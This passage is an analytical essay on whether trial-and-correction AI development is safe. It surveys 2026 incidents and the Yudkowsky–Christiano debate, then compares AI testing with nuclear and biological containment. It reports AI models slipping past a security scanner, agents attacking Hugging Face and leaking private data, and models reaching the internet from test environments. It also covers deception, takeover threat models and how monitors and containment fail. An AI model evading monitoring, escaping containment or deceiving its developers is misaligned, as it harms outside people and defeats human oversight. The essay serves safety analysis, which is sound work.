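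Even with access limited, the model could still affect people who weren't using it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this point in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* by comparing such incidents to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers.

Transformer also criticizes OpenAI for taking so long to tell the public. OpenAI disclosed the upload at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehavior. The repair doesn't explain the whole delay. A company has a good reason to fix a weakness before describing it, but OpenAI had restored access several weeks before it published. Other developers building long-running agents could have used the warning in the meantime.

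OpenAI voluntarily paused the model and disclosed what happened. It deserves some credit for that, and thezvi praises it for taking the model offline and for an unusually candid report. A company under more commercial pressure could have kept the model running and said nothing, and outsiders would probably never have known.

thezvi's deeper objection concerns what OpenAI repaired. Iteration can work if each failure leads the developer to the underlying problem, but a developer that only patches the latest symptom will face a more capable model with the same problem. On this view, OpenAI mostly got better at catching the model's attempts and did not remove its motive for making them. It might have been right to declare the training run a failure and start over, as Brooks advised in 1975, though thezvi concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar. The worry about keeping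 the model is that further training could teach it to hide its misbehavior. It had been open about getting around the scanner, and a model that learned to keep quiet would be harder to catch.

To answer this objection, OpenAI would have to publish both how often the model attempts something forbidden and how often the monitor catches it. Suppose the model used to make 100 attempts a month. If training cuts this to ten and the monitor catches nine, one gets through. If the model still makes 100 and the monitor catches 99, one also gets through. But in the second case the company depends almost entirely on the monitor, and a later model that learned to evade it could get through 100 times a month. OpenAI's account of the replay is consistent with either case.

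## Does learning by trial still work when one trial can do lasting harm?

OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that repairing its long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment." The repair was a fairly easy case for the method, since OpenAI spotted the failure, lost little by it and could take the model offline. Trial and correction works when four conditions hold:

1. Somebody notices the failure.
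2. The harm is bounded, so that the lesson doesn't cost more than it is worth.
3. Somebody can undo the failure.
4. The lesson carries over to the next version.

The attack on Hugging Face met these conditions less well. OpenAI was not the first to notice it. The harm stayed limited partly because the agents were only trying to get a passing score and had little reason to destroy anything. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but nobody could take back the private data that agents had made public. OpenAI applied the lesson only in part, since another of its models got onto the internet in September.

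Learning by trial can still work when the possible harm is small, even if it is permanent, or when it is large but reversible. It breaks down when the harm is both large and permanent, as it could be if someone stole a model that can break into well-defended systems. In such cases, the developer has to learn what it needs from earlier, safer trials. Much of the argument over how to develop AI is about whether that is possible.

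### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for about two decades, made the best-known argument that learning by trial would fail in this case. He included it in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He thinks researchers would work out how to align a very powerful AI system if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he argues that at some level of ability, a system with the wrong goals could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. The first attempt at that level, which he calls the first critical try, therefore has to succeed.

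Developers can study weaker systems for as long as they like before then. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why the lessons may not carry over:

- Some faults require ability. A system can't pretend to be well-behaved until it understands that its makers are testing it and what they hope to see.
- Some faults require an opportunity. A system that has no chance of overpowering its makers never faces the choice, so its good behavior says little about what it would do with the chance. Similarly, an employer who has watched a clerk handle ten dollars honestly knows little about how he would handle ten million.
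- Ability may grow quickly, and several safeguards that worked on weaker systems may then fail at about the same time. A fault that a first patch suppressed could also return.

His rough guess at the scale of the problem is that about half of all faults first appear after the system starts deceiving its makers. That figure only restates his assumption that deception appears at a typical time for a fault, and he has no data on when faults appear.

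Researchers could try to produce, in a laboratory, the faults that would otherwise appear later. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help if they foresee every important fault, create it in a weak system, and find a remedy that still works in a strong one. He doubts that they can do all this. He also thinks that building only weak systems would not be enough, because somebody else would eventually build a strong one.

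In terms of the four conditions, Yudkowsky holds that harm at the critical level is neither bounded nor reversible, and that lessons from below that level don't carry over well enough. He needs both claims, because engineers can get something right the first time if their earlier tests resemble it closely. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith separates the claim that the first critical try has to succeed from the claim that developers can't learn enough from similar situations with lower stakes. The second claim is much easier to dispute.

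OpenAI's long-running model is a mild example in Yudkowsky's favor, because its fault became visible only when a model was good enough to act on it. But nobody has observed a model anywhere near the level Yudkowsky has in mind, so his case about that level rests on reasoning and a comparison with human evolution.

A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on extinction. If a model can help design a dangerous pathogen and its weights leak, the developer can't recall that copy and try again, even if humanity is in no danger. Each kind of lasting harm has its own critical try, and some could come well before the one that worries Yudkowsky.

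### How much can weaker systems teach?

The most useful reply to Yudkowsky is Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), partly because it concedes so much. Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and he agrees that the first critical try has to succeed. But he accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly concluding from this that earlier experiments and failures can't teach anything about alignment. Yudkowsky does allow that they teach something, so their dispute here is over how much.

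Christiano expects lessons from weaker systems to carry over to stronger ones because developers keep training as ability gradually increases, and he sees nothing in the foreseeable methods that would require a sudden leap. He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long, because training rewards impressive work and would tend to weed out a system that held back. He therefore expects that by the time a model can do something overwhelming, people will have seen earlier models do something slightly less impressive.

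Yudkowsky worries that a deceptive system would hide every other fault it has. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they have lost anyway, and if they succeed, they can then study the faults it would have hidden, so he thinks this concealment doesn't change the overall odds much. His argument works if researchers have enough time between solving deception and reaching the critical level, but Christiano himself expects that there may not be much time between weak systems and very strong ones.

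*Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay that sides with Yudkowsky, quotes a similar point from the researcher Sam Marks to argue against it. Marks expects that AI systems may behave deceptively before they can do it competently, which would give developers some chances to learn. The evidence from 2026 fits this fairly well, because the failures came while the models were still easy to catch, at least for anyone who was looking. OpenAI's long-running model told its user that it was getting around a security scanner, and hundreds of agents discussed the attack on Hugging Face in writing.

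These cases can't settle the question, because a model that successfully deceived its developer wouldn't be on the list. They do show that even a developer who sees a warning can fail to act on it for ordinary reasons. On June 27, OpenAI staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but let the run continue.

Christiano anticipated this sort of failure. He points out that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. People stop defending a bridge's design once the bridge collapses, but a developer will be tempted to keep using a model that oversteps its limits once in a thousand sessions, because it is still useful in the other 999. Christiano concludes that being able to learn early makes the scientific problem much more tractable than Yudkowsky thinks, but that the institutional problem remains very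 hard.

He admits that he states most of his disagreements without much argument, and he thinks nobody yet knows how difficult alignment is. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay that draws on Christiano and Carlsmith, likewise calls an AI takeover plausible but objects to Yudkowsky's confidence, which it puts at more than 98%. Someone could reject that figure and still think the risk is far too high for a casual trial.

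### Gradual progress, sudden harm

OpenAI has made gradual learning company policy. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes how the company changed its mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems would go from toy problems to changing the world, so it thought the only way to practice was to treat current models with much more caution than they seemed to need. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety," because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

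The statement is more careful than that phrase suggests. In it, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which concedes part of Yudkowsky's premise. OpenAI also accepts that some models may pose risks that are unacceptable even given their benefits. It might then test such a model in a secure setting, give it only to trusted users, or release things the AI has developed but not the AI itself. OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement how it would recognize such a model.

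Harm can also jump while ability grows gradually. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed a simulated attack with 32 steps. A model that can't retry would complete that attack less than 0.1% of the time if it had an 80% chance of success at each step, 3% of the time at 90%, and 72% of the time at 99%. Both improvements would look like steady progress on a test of single steps, but an outsider's network would be fairly safe from the first two models and in serious danger from the third. Retries would change where the jump occurs, but a long task will still tend to have one.

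The commentator thezvi makes a more general version of this objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He expects "phase changes," points at which precautions that used to work stop working or no longer match the danger. He supports iterative deployment at present and thinks making models available has helped on balance, but he considers iterative deployment a good method only if the developer also uses it to find out when to stop. He would allow bolder trials with a model that stays on the developer's servers than with one whose weights are public, because the developer can still withdraw a hosted model.

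In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, who helps run an AI governance program at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be so similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, objected that gradual release can expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. He called it "reckless experimenting on the public."

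### Was OpenAI too careful with GPT-2?

Miles Brundage, the former employee mentioned in the title of Nolan's article, had led policy research at OpenAI. He praised most of the 2025 statement but objected to its account of GPT-2, which it gives as an example of the old approach, in which OpenAI treated a model with more caution than its apparent power called for. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The language model could write a few coherent paragraphs before it drifted into nonsense. OpenAI withheld the full model at first because it feared misuse, then released a partial version, and published the whole model months later. Critics at the time called the fears overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

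Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, said nobody's reasons depended on AGI arriving suddenly. OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each, an approach it now calls iterative deployment, and many security experts thanked it. He worried less about the history than about the lesson OpenAI seemed to draw from it. He thought the passage set a burden of proof under which concerns are alarmist, and a company should keep releasing models, unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems."

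OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. It did change the passage, though it is unclear whether it did so because of Brundage. thezvi quotes an earlier version saying that OpenAI "didn't release the model", while the current text says that it "initially didn't release" it. The change makes the passage slightly more accurate, but it still attributes the caution to a belief in sudden progress, the part Brundage disputed.

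Another passage in the statement partly answers Brundage by saying that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, which is the opposite of waiting for overwhelming evidence. OpenAI's conduct since then supports both readings. In August 2026 it slowed GPT-6 Astra without waiting for proof, because it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. But the decision on June 27 to let a suspicious test run continue looks much more like the attitude Brundage described.

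Brundage seems right about GPT-2. The model turned out to be harmless, but nobody could be sure of that in February 2019, and the precaution only delayed the release by some months. It also made sense to leave the irreversible step, publishing the full weights, until last. As thezvi says, the concerns look silly only in hindsight. A company would be wrong to conclude from trials that went well, as this one did, that caution is usually a mistake.

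### LeCun's jet engines

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the idea of a first critical try misdescribes engineering. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time as Meta's chief AI scientist, he compares Yudkowsky's scenario to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it without tests, and hoping it doesn't blow up, which nobody would do. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful refinement, and he expects AI to follow the same course.

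The comparison fairly describes how people made jets safe. A crash is hard to miss, and its harm is terrible but limited to the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. The deaths are irreversible, but an airline can ground the other planes of that type. Lessons from one engine apply well to the next because it obeys the same physics and can't behave differently when an inspector is present. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in this process of trial and error. The aviation industry survived those losses and could keep making its planes safer.

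LeCun accepts some losses for AI too. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that slight mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with cars and airplanes, but "will not wipe out humanity." His argument depends on that last claim, which the comparison with jets can't support because no jet could have wiped out humanity. Yudkowsky doesn't propose skipping tests either, but he fears that the tests a developer can survive won't reveal enough about how a system will behave once a failure could be fatal.

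LeCun also told TIME that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that designers could build AI systems that can't produce output that violates their guardrails. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. If he is right about the guardrails, a future design might meet all four conditions, but the large language models that companies are testing now aren't built that way.

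The events of 2026 haven't changed LeCun's mind. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents' isolation was leaky and badly designed. Better monitoring and more careful set-up would probably have prevented the worst of them, but a preventable accident can still do permanent harm. Most airliner crashes were probably preventable too, but engineers often didn't know what to prevent until after the crash.

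### When is a full trial worth its risk?

A developer who can't settle these arguments still has to decide whether to build the next trial model. It can often learn part of what it needs from a stand-in, meaning a smaller, weaker or simulated system, so the full trial should get credit only for what it adds. Let G be the value of what the full trial teaches beyond the best stand-in, p the chance that the trial does lasting harm, and H the size of that harm. The developer should build the full trial only if

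G > p × H.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the lessons of a full trial are worth $500 million and a stand-in would provide $420 million of that value, so G is $80 million. If the trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $50 billion of lasting harm, the expected harm is $50 million and the trial is worth running. A 1 in 100 chance would raise the expected harm to $500 million, and the trial would no longer be worth running.

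The rule is simple but hard to apply, because the answer in this example changes somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and nobody can estimate the risk from an untried model that precisely. To show from experience alone that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 similar trials without a disaster. Good arguments about a model's abilities and safeguards can partly make up for the missing experience. Even a rough estimate is useful if it puts the expected harm at a hundred times the value of the lesson, or at a hundredth of it.

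H also has to include harm to everyone, but a company may count only the harm it expects to pay for. If the developer in the example expects to pay for only $1 billion of the $50 billion, its expected loss is $10 million even at a 1 in 100 chance, and it runs the trial. Outsiders would bear the rest of the harm without having agreed to the risk.

The formula doesn't include earnings. A trial model that writes its developer's software may be worth far more for that work than for anything it teaches, so the company will naturally want to count the money. If it does, it is deciding whether to deploy the model, and it can no longer excuse missing safeguards on the grounds that the model is unfinished.

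If H is human extinction, the harm is so large that the rule forbids the trial even when p is very small. Yudkowsky thinks p is close to 1 at the critical level, and LeCun treats it as practically zero, so they would reach opposite answers with the same formula. For lesser harms, such as the theft of dangerous weights, the rule leaves more room to compare trials.

### How the risk adds up

The formula covers one trial, but developers run many. The following two cases are illustrations, not estimates of real risk, and they assume that the trials are independent.

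In the first case, a developer runs fifty trials, each with a 1% chance of a disaster. The chance that all fifty avoid one is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. Each trial might pass the test on its own, because the value of what it teaches can outweigh a 1% chance of moderate harm. But somebody who approves the trials one at a time may never notice the 39% risk of the whole program.

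In the second case, there are only eight trials, but the models get more capable and the risk doubles each time.

| Trial | Chance of disaster in this trial | Chance of at least one disaster so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 23.4% |

The total risk of a disaster across the eight trials is about 23%, and the last two trials account for almost three-quarters of it. A developer has a 94% chance of completing the first six without a disaster. That record would probably make it quite confident, but the last two trials carry a combined risk of 18%. If a disaster would do $50 billion of harm, as in the earlier example, a lesson worth $80 million would justify only the first trial.

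The small increments that Brooks recommended should help with AI too, since a model that differs little from the last one is less likely to surprise its developer. But smaller steps also mean more trials. Five steps that each carry a 10% risk of disaster give a 41% chance of disaster overall, and fifty steps a tenth of the size, each with a 1% risk, give 39%. Smaller steps reduce the total risk much only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. If a developer replaced the fifty steps with a hundred half-sized ones, each with a quarter of the risk, the total would drop from 39% to 22%.

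The gain is larger if the developer learns. Suppose that the first of fifty trials has a 1% risk and that the lessons from each trial cut the risk of the next by 10%. The total risk across all fifty is then under 10%. OpenAI's statement describes this situation, while the doubling table is closer to the one Yudkowsky describes. The developer's early record looks much the same in both, with a run of trials in which nothing terrible happened. To tell which situation it is in, the developer has to check whether minor failures and near misses are getting rarer or more serious as its models improve.

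### Does a delayed release make things worse?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from June 2026, argues that keeping a doubtful model inside the company until it is safe can increase the danger. If the developer delays the release but keeps developing models and using them internally, the strongest models stay out of public view for longer and the gap between them and the public ones grows.

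The essay is mainly concerned with a takeover by a misaligned AI, or by a small group of people using one. A company first uses a model internally to help build its successor. If the internal model does most of the research, its goals may shape the successor's. Testing the successor before release may then be too late, because it could pass the test while hiding its goals. On this account, the decision that matters is whether to let a model do AI research, which the company makes a stage before the release test.

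Delaying a release also keeps outside researchers from studying the model, and governments and voters may not realize what AI can do. The essay's examples include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had by then been using internally for four months, and the US government's restrictions on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. Its author thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training, since the risk of a global catastrophe from a model of that level was low.

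One objection is that release gives many more people the chance to misuse the model. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that this advantage should fade over a few years because release also lets more defenders prepare. That seems more plausible for software than for biology, where defenses take longer to build.

Release also helps competitors, who can use a public model in their own research or train on its answers. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage, since it speeds up AI development everywhere and shrinks the leader's lead. A company could try to block such use, as Anthropic has begun to do. A middle course may be to give selected outsiders access first, as happened with Mythos Preview. According to the essay, this loses most of the benefits of a public release but keeps one of the most important, a head start for defenders.

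The argument works well against delaying only the release. It is a less convincing reason to release a dangerous model early, because a company can also close the gap by slowing its own development and internal use, without releasing the model. The essay likewise recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows down internally. If a model can nearly automate AI research, the author would prefer that companies release it before using it for that research, so that faults appear first where the stakes are lower. A model too dangerous for either use might also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

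## How do other fields build trial versions of dangerous things?

Nuclear engineers and biologists had to decide whether to run dangerous trials long before AI developers did. Like Brooks's programmers, they couldn't get everything right on paper, so they looked for ways to learn from a trial version without suffering the worst harm it could cause. Some of their methods worked very well, and others failed badly.

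### A reactor built in layers

The first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite and uranium that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in the fall of 1942. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split and release more neutrons, which can then split other nuclei. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If k is below 1, any burst of neutrons dies away. If k is above 1, the reaction keeps growing. At exactly 1, the reaction just sustains itself, and the pile is called critical.

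Nobody had ever built a critical pile, but the builders could measure how close they were. Uranium gives off a few neutrons on its own, and a pile below the critical point multiplies them. Each one leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k). That makes 10 neutrons for every original one when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. The inverse of the count is much better for forecasting than the count itself, because it falls steadily toward zero as k approaches 1, while the count shoots up.

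Every night the builders left a piece of indium foil near the center of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity, to allow for the pile's growing size. These are some of the readings in Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952):

| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
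|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last column's figures for layers 29 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49. A line through the figures for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at about layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. A forecast from the first line would have put the critical point about seven layers too early, which is the safer direction for an error, and forecasts made closer to that point would have been more accurate.

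The builders' calculations overestimated how high the pile had to be to become critical. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) reports that they had already tested thirty smaller piles that could not become critical. Even so, the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that the full pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. A team that trusted the estimate and took no readings could have built well past the critical point without knowing it.

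The builders also installed ways to stop the reaction before the pile could sustain one. Well before layer 56, they inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and removed them only once a day to take a reading. Any one strip could keep the finished pile below critical. Magnets held two safety rods outside the pile. If the neutron intensity passed a set limit, the magnets released the rods and weights pulled them in.

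The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes the cruder safeguards the group added for the first run, on December 2. One man stood ready with an axe to cut a rope and release another rod, and a small squad waited to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. Late that morning the automatic rod slammed into the pile because its limit was set too low, and Fermi called a lunch break.

In the afternoon k reached 1.0006. With all the cadmium out, the intensity doubled about once a minute, slow enough for people to control by hand. The growth was slow because a small share of neutrons come out seconds after a nucleus splits, and while k is only slightly above 1, the reaction can't grow without them. The first run ended at half a watt. Ten days later the group went up to 200 watts and stopped there to limit the radiation outside the building.

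Even with these precautions, the pile had no radiation shield or cooling system and stood in the middle of Chicago, whose residents knew nothing about it. Fermi had persuaded Arthur Compton, who ran the project, that his calculations ruled out a runaway reaction. Government historians later called the experiment a gamble.

### A prototype that killed its operators

SL-1 was a prototype of a small reactor that the US Army wanted for radar stations in the Arctic. Soldiers were supposed to be able to assemble the reactor in a few hours and run it for three years on one load of fuel. SL-1 started up in the Idaho desert in 1958. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the country's reactors, considered a containment structure unnecessary because the site was remote and the reactor's power was low.

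A reactor that has to run for years starts with much more fuel than it needs to become critical, and its control rods hold the excess in check. In SL-1, pulling out the central rod was enough to start the reaction.

On the evening of January 3, 1961, three men were reconnecting the rods to their motors after maintenance. The job required them to lift a rod about three inches by hand. The central rod came up about 20 inches, and the reaction grew so fast that it no longer depended on the delayed neutrons that had given Fermi's group time to react. Within milliseconds it released about 130 megajoules, roughly the energy in a gallon of gasoline. Some of the cooling water flashed to steam and drove the water above it against the lid. The impact threw the whole reactor vessel nine feet into the air, and all three men died.

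General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) concludes that only someone pulling the central rod by hand fits the evidence. Nobody knows why it came up so far, but the rods had been sticking in the weeks before, so it may have come free suddenly. Other crew members knew that pulling out the central rod was dangerous. Idaho National Laboratory recounts that they had talked about yanking it out if the Russians ever came to their radar station.

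The official investigators blamed the operating contractor and the Commission, not the crew. The contractor had let the reactor deteriorate and kept running it, and the Commission had not made clear who was responsible for continuing safety checks. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath*, a commissioner told Congress that future designs would not allow a reactor to become critical when a single rod moved. The *Pm-1 Reactor Core Final Design Report* describes a core that meets this standard by staying shut down even with one of its six rods stuck all the way out. Chicago Pile-1 had a similar margin in 1942, because any one strip could hold the reaction down.

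The remote site did protect the public. Radioactive iodine drifted toward a nearby town but thinned out to well below any level of concern for health, and surveyors found almost no contamination beyond the reactor's yard. But distance didn't protect the operators, and the Commission had treated it as a reason to leave out another barrier.

### A bomb two and a half times too strong

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected five or six megatons (million tons of TNT), according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but it produced 15.

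About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it makes tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog explains that the designers had assumed the rest, lithium-7, would not react. But the very fast neutrons that fusion releases break up lithium-7, which also makes tritium, so the lithium-7 was fuel too.

An earlier full-scale test, in 1952, could not have revealed the mistake because that device used liquid heavy hydrogen as fuel instead of lithium. No one could stop Bravo partway through to take a reading, as Fermi's group had done at each stage.

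The Castle Bravo test caused far more fallout than scientists had predicted, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017). The fallout reached inhabited atolls, whose people had to leave, and a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. One of the boat's 23 crew members died the same year as the test.

Distance gave much more protection against the blast than against the fallout, because fallout travels with the wind. The range at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the bomb's yield, so a bomb 2.5 times as strong as planned does the same damage only about 36% farther away, which a generous safety margin can cover.

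### Bacteria that die outside the laboratory

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from unrelated organisms and put it into bacteria, which copied it. Nobody knew whether the new bacteria might cause disease. Leading researchers suspended some experiments in 1974, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues concluded in their *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) that most of the research should proceed, with containment matched to the estimated risk and planned as part of each experiment. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available.

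Some of the barriers were physical, such as ventilated hoods and sealed laboratories. Others were biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive in nature and carriers of DNA that grew only in particular hosts. For some experiments, American rules issued in 1976 required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory.

A liter of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so a survival rate of one in 100 million would leave 10,000 survivors if the whole liter escaped. If the physical barriers stopped all but one cell in a million, the expected number of survivors outside would fall to 0.01. This calculation assumes the two barriers fail independently, but it shows why biologists wanted both.

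The Asilomar safeguards were supposed to be strictest at the start, and researchers would relax them as they learned more. Brooks's project did the opposite and tightened control as a program approached its users, which makes sense if the danger comes from wide use. The Asilomar order seems more fitting for a trial model that may have dangerous capabilities, because it suits cases where the danger comes from not knowing what the thing can do.

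The feared diseases did not appear, and the American government loosened its rules within a few years. But the meeting's participants largely set aside deliberate misuse. Laboratory containment can also fail. In 1978 a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease, apparently from the laboratory, and died.

### Is there a neutron count for AI?

AI developers can partly imitate Fermi's approach by testing checkpoints during training, forecasting what the next one will be able to do, and stopping if a result worries them. But they have no quantity like k. The error in predicting the next word usually falls smoothly as models grow, but nobody knows how low it must fall before a model can break into a bank's computers.

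A better candidate is the success rate on each step of a long task. In the earlier 32-step attack example, a modest gain on each step made a rare success likely, and a developer who tracked the steps could anticipate that jump. But this works only for dangers that somebody has already thought of and divided into steps, whereas neutron counting measured the whole reaction.

Errors in testing AI models also tend to make the models seem safer than they are. Early neutron readings made the critical point look closer than it was, but tests of a model can make a threshold look farther away, because a model that fails may succeed with better tools or more time. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently in it.

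Castle Bravo shows how a forecast can fail when it leaves something out. Similarly, measurements of single agents, however precise, would not have predicted what hundreds of OpenAI's agents did together in July.

### Stopping devices for models

AI developers can more easily copy the practice of installing the means of stopping first. A developer can build and test a way to pause a model before starting a run. It can also build several that work in different ways, like the Chicago devices, which relied on magnets, a rope and a liquid, so that one fault was unlikely to disable them all. When the automatic shutdown failed in OpenAI's later training run, a separate shutdown method and someone standing by to use it might have stopped the model in minutes instead of hours.

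An equivalent of the rule that followed SL-1 would also be useful for AI. No single mistake should be enough to give a dangerous model access to the outside world. Anthropic's three break-ins all depended on one misunderstanding about whether the test computers had an internet connection. A second barrier, or a monitor that paused any model contacting a real address, could have made that mistake harmless.

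But stopping a model may not stop the harm. Inserting the control rods ends a reactor's chain reaction, but the fuel stays hot and radioactive. Similarly, an agent that has been shut down may leave behind stolen passwords or copies of the model on other people's machines. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to require a kill switch in the most powerful models, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026). Such a switch would work only on copies that the developer still controls.

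Safety also depends on how much time people have to react. Delayed neutrons gave Fermi's group minutes, while no operator could have reacted in time at SL-1. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took days, so OpenAI could have intervened if it had understood the warnings. Nothing in the way models work guarantees as much time in the next case.

### Distance and small amounts

Testing at a remote site doesn't protect against a model that is connected to the internet. The nearest equivalent is to disconnect the model completely, as Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested to AFP after the July attack. That would prevent many accidents, but it also rules out work that needs outside data or services. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran tests without their usual monitoring when they thought the models were offline. As with SL-1, trust in one barrier may have made another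 seem less necessary.

The weakened bacteria worked normally in the laboratory but could not live outside it. They have no good counterpart among full-strength models, because a model's weights work on any suitable computers. A developer can instead study a smaller or less able model, but that may change what they can learn from the trial.

Limiting the amount of material on hand helps differently with AI than with nuclear reactors. Half of Chicago Pile-1 could not sustain a reaction, and half of a model's weights won't run, but one complete copy of the weights is enough to run the model. Nuclear inspectors can also weigh material to find out whether some is missing, but a similar check would not reveal a copied model because copying a file removes nothing.

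A developer can limit the number of agents it runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands for its July tests. A test with fewer tasks would need fewer agents, though its scores would be less precise. The usual margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points with 898 independent tasks and about 10 with 100. The less precise score is often enough to tell whether a model has become dangerous, and far fewer agents would be available to help one another if something went wrong.

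### Pathogens, test flights and sealed laboratories

METR has compared powerful AI models with pathogens and nuclear technology, and all three can endanger the public before anyone sells or releases them. The risk of theft is more like that of pathogens, because a stolen model can be copied and a small sample of a pathogen can multiply, whereas weapons-grade nuclear material is scarce and hard to make. But AI companies use trial models to write their software, so unlike a laboratory that stores smallpox, they have a daily reason to loosen the containment.

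Steven Adler's comparison with a test flight that crashes on bystanders shows why the risk is unfair. It also suggests a remedy, since test pilots can make early flights over empty land. But it understates the problem of copies, because a crashed plane, unlike a copied model, can't be used again elsewhere. Transformer contrasts AI testing with an imaginary arena where General Motors employees drive trucks whose engines work only inside it. Developers would like a model that works only where they test it, but weights also work outside the test site.

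Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told AFP that developers should treat test environments like biocontainment laboratories. He is right that they should plan for escape even if they don't intend to release the model. But a microbe escapes through a leak or somebody's mistake and can't plan a way around a barrier. Suppose a barrier has one flaw, which could be in any of 10,000 places. An accident that hits one place at random gets through once in 10,000 times on average, while an agent that checks every place always gets through. A developer therefore can't rely on an average leak rate as a biologist might.

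Dan Lahav heads Irregular, Anthropic's partner in the misconfigured tests. He told AFP that building such environments was "a very hard research challenge" and that models get harder to supervise as they become more capable. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the testing organization Palisade Research, expects models to get better at hiding their behavior too.

Lohn also wants developers to keep testing models with lower guardrails, so that people know in advance what future models will be able to do. This fits his comparison, because biologists study dangerous microbes at full strength, but in their most secure laboratories. By the same logic, a developer that removes a model's safeguards for a test should strengthen containment and watch the model more closely. In July, OpenAI removed the filters but watched less closely.

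## What can be learned from a safer stand-in?

A developer that can't yet contain a dangerous model can still learn something about it from a safer stand-in. METR wants companies to avoid building any model their safeguards can't handle. To know in advance whether their safeguards could handle a model, a company has to study something less dangerous first.

### Forecasting a large model from small ones

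The usual forecasting tool is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. For the error in predicting the next word, the standard formula is

L = aC^b + c

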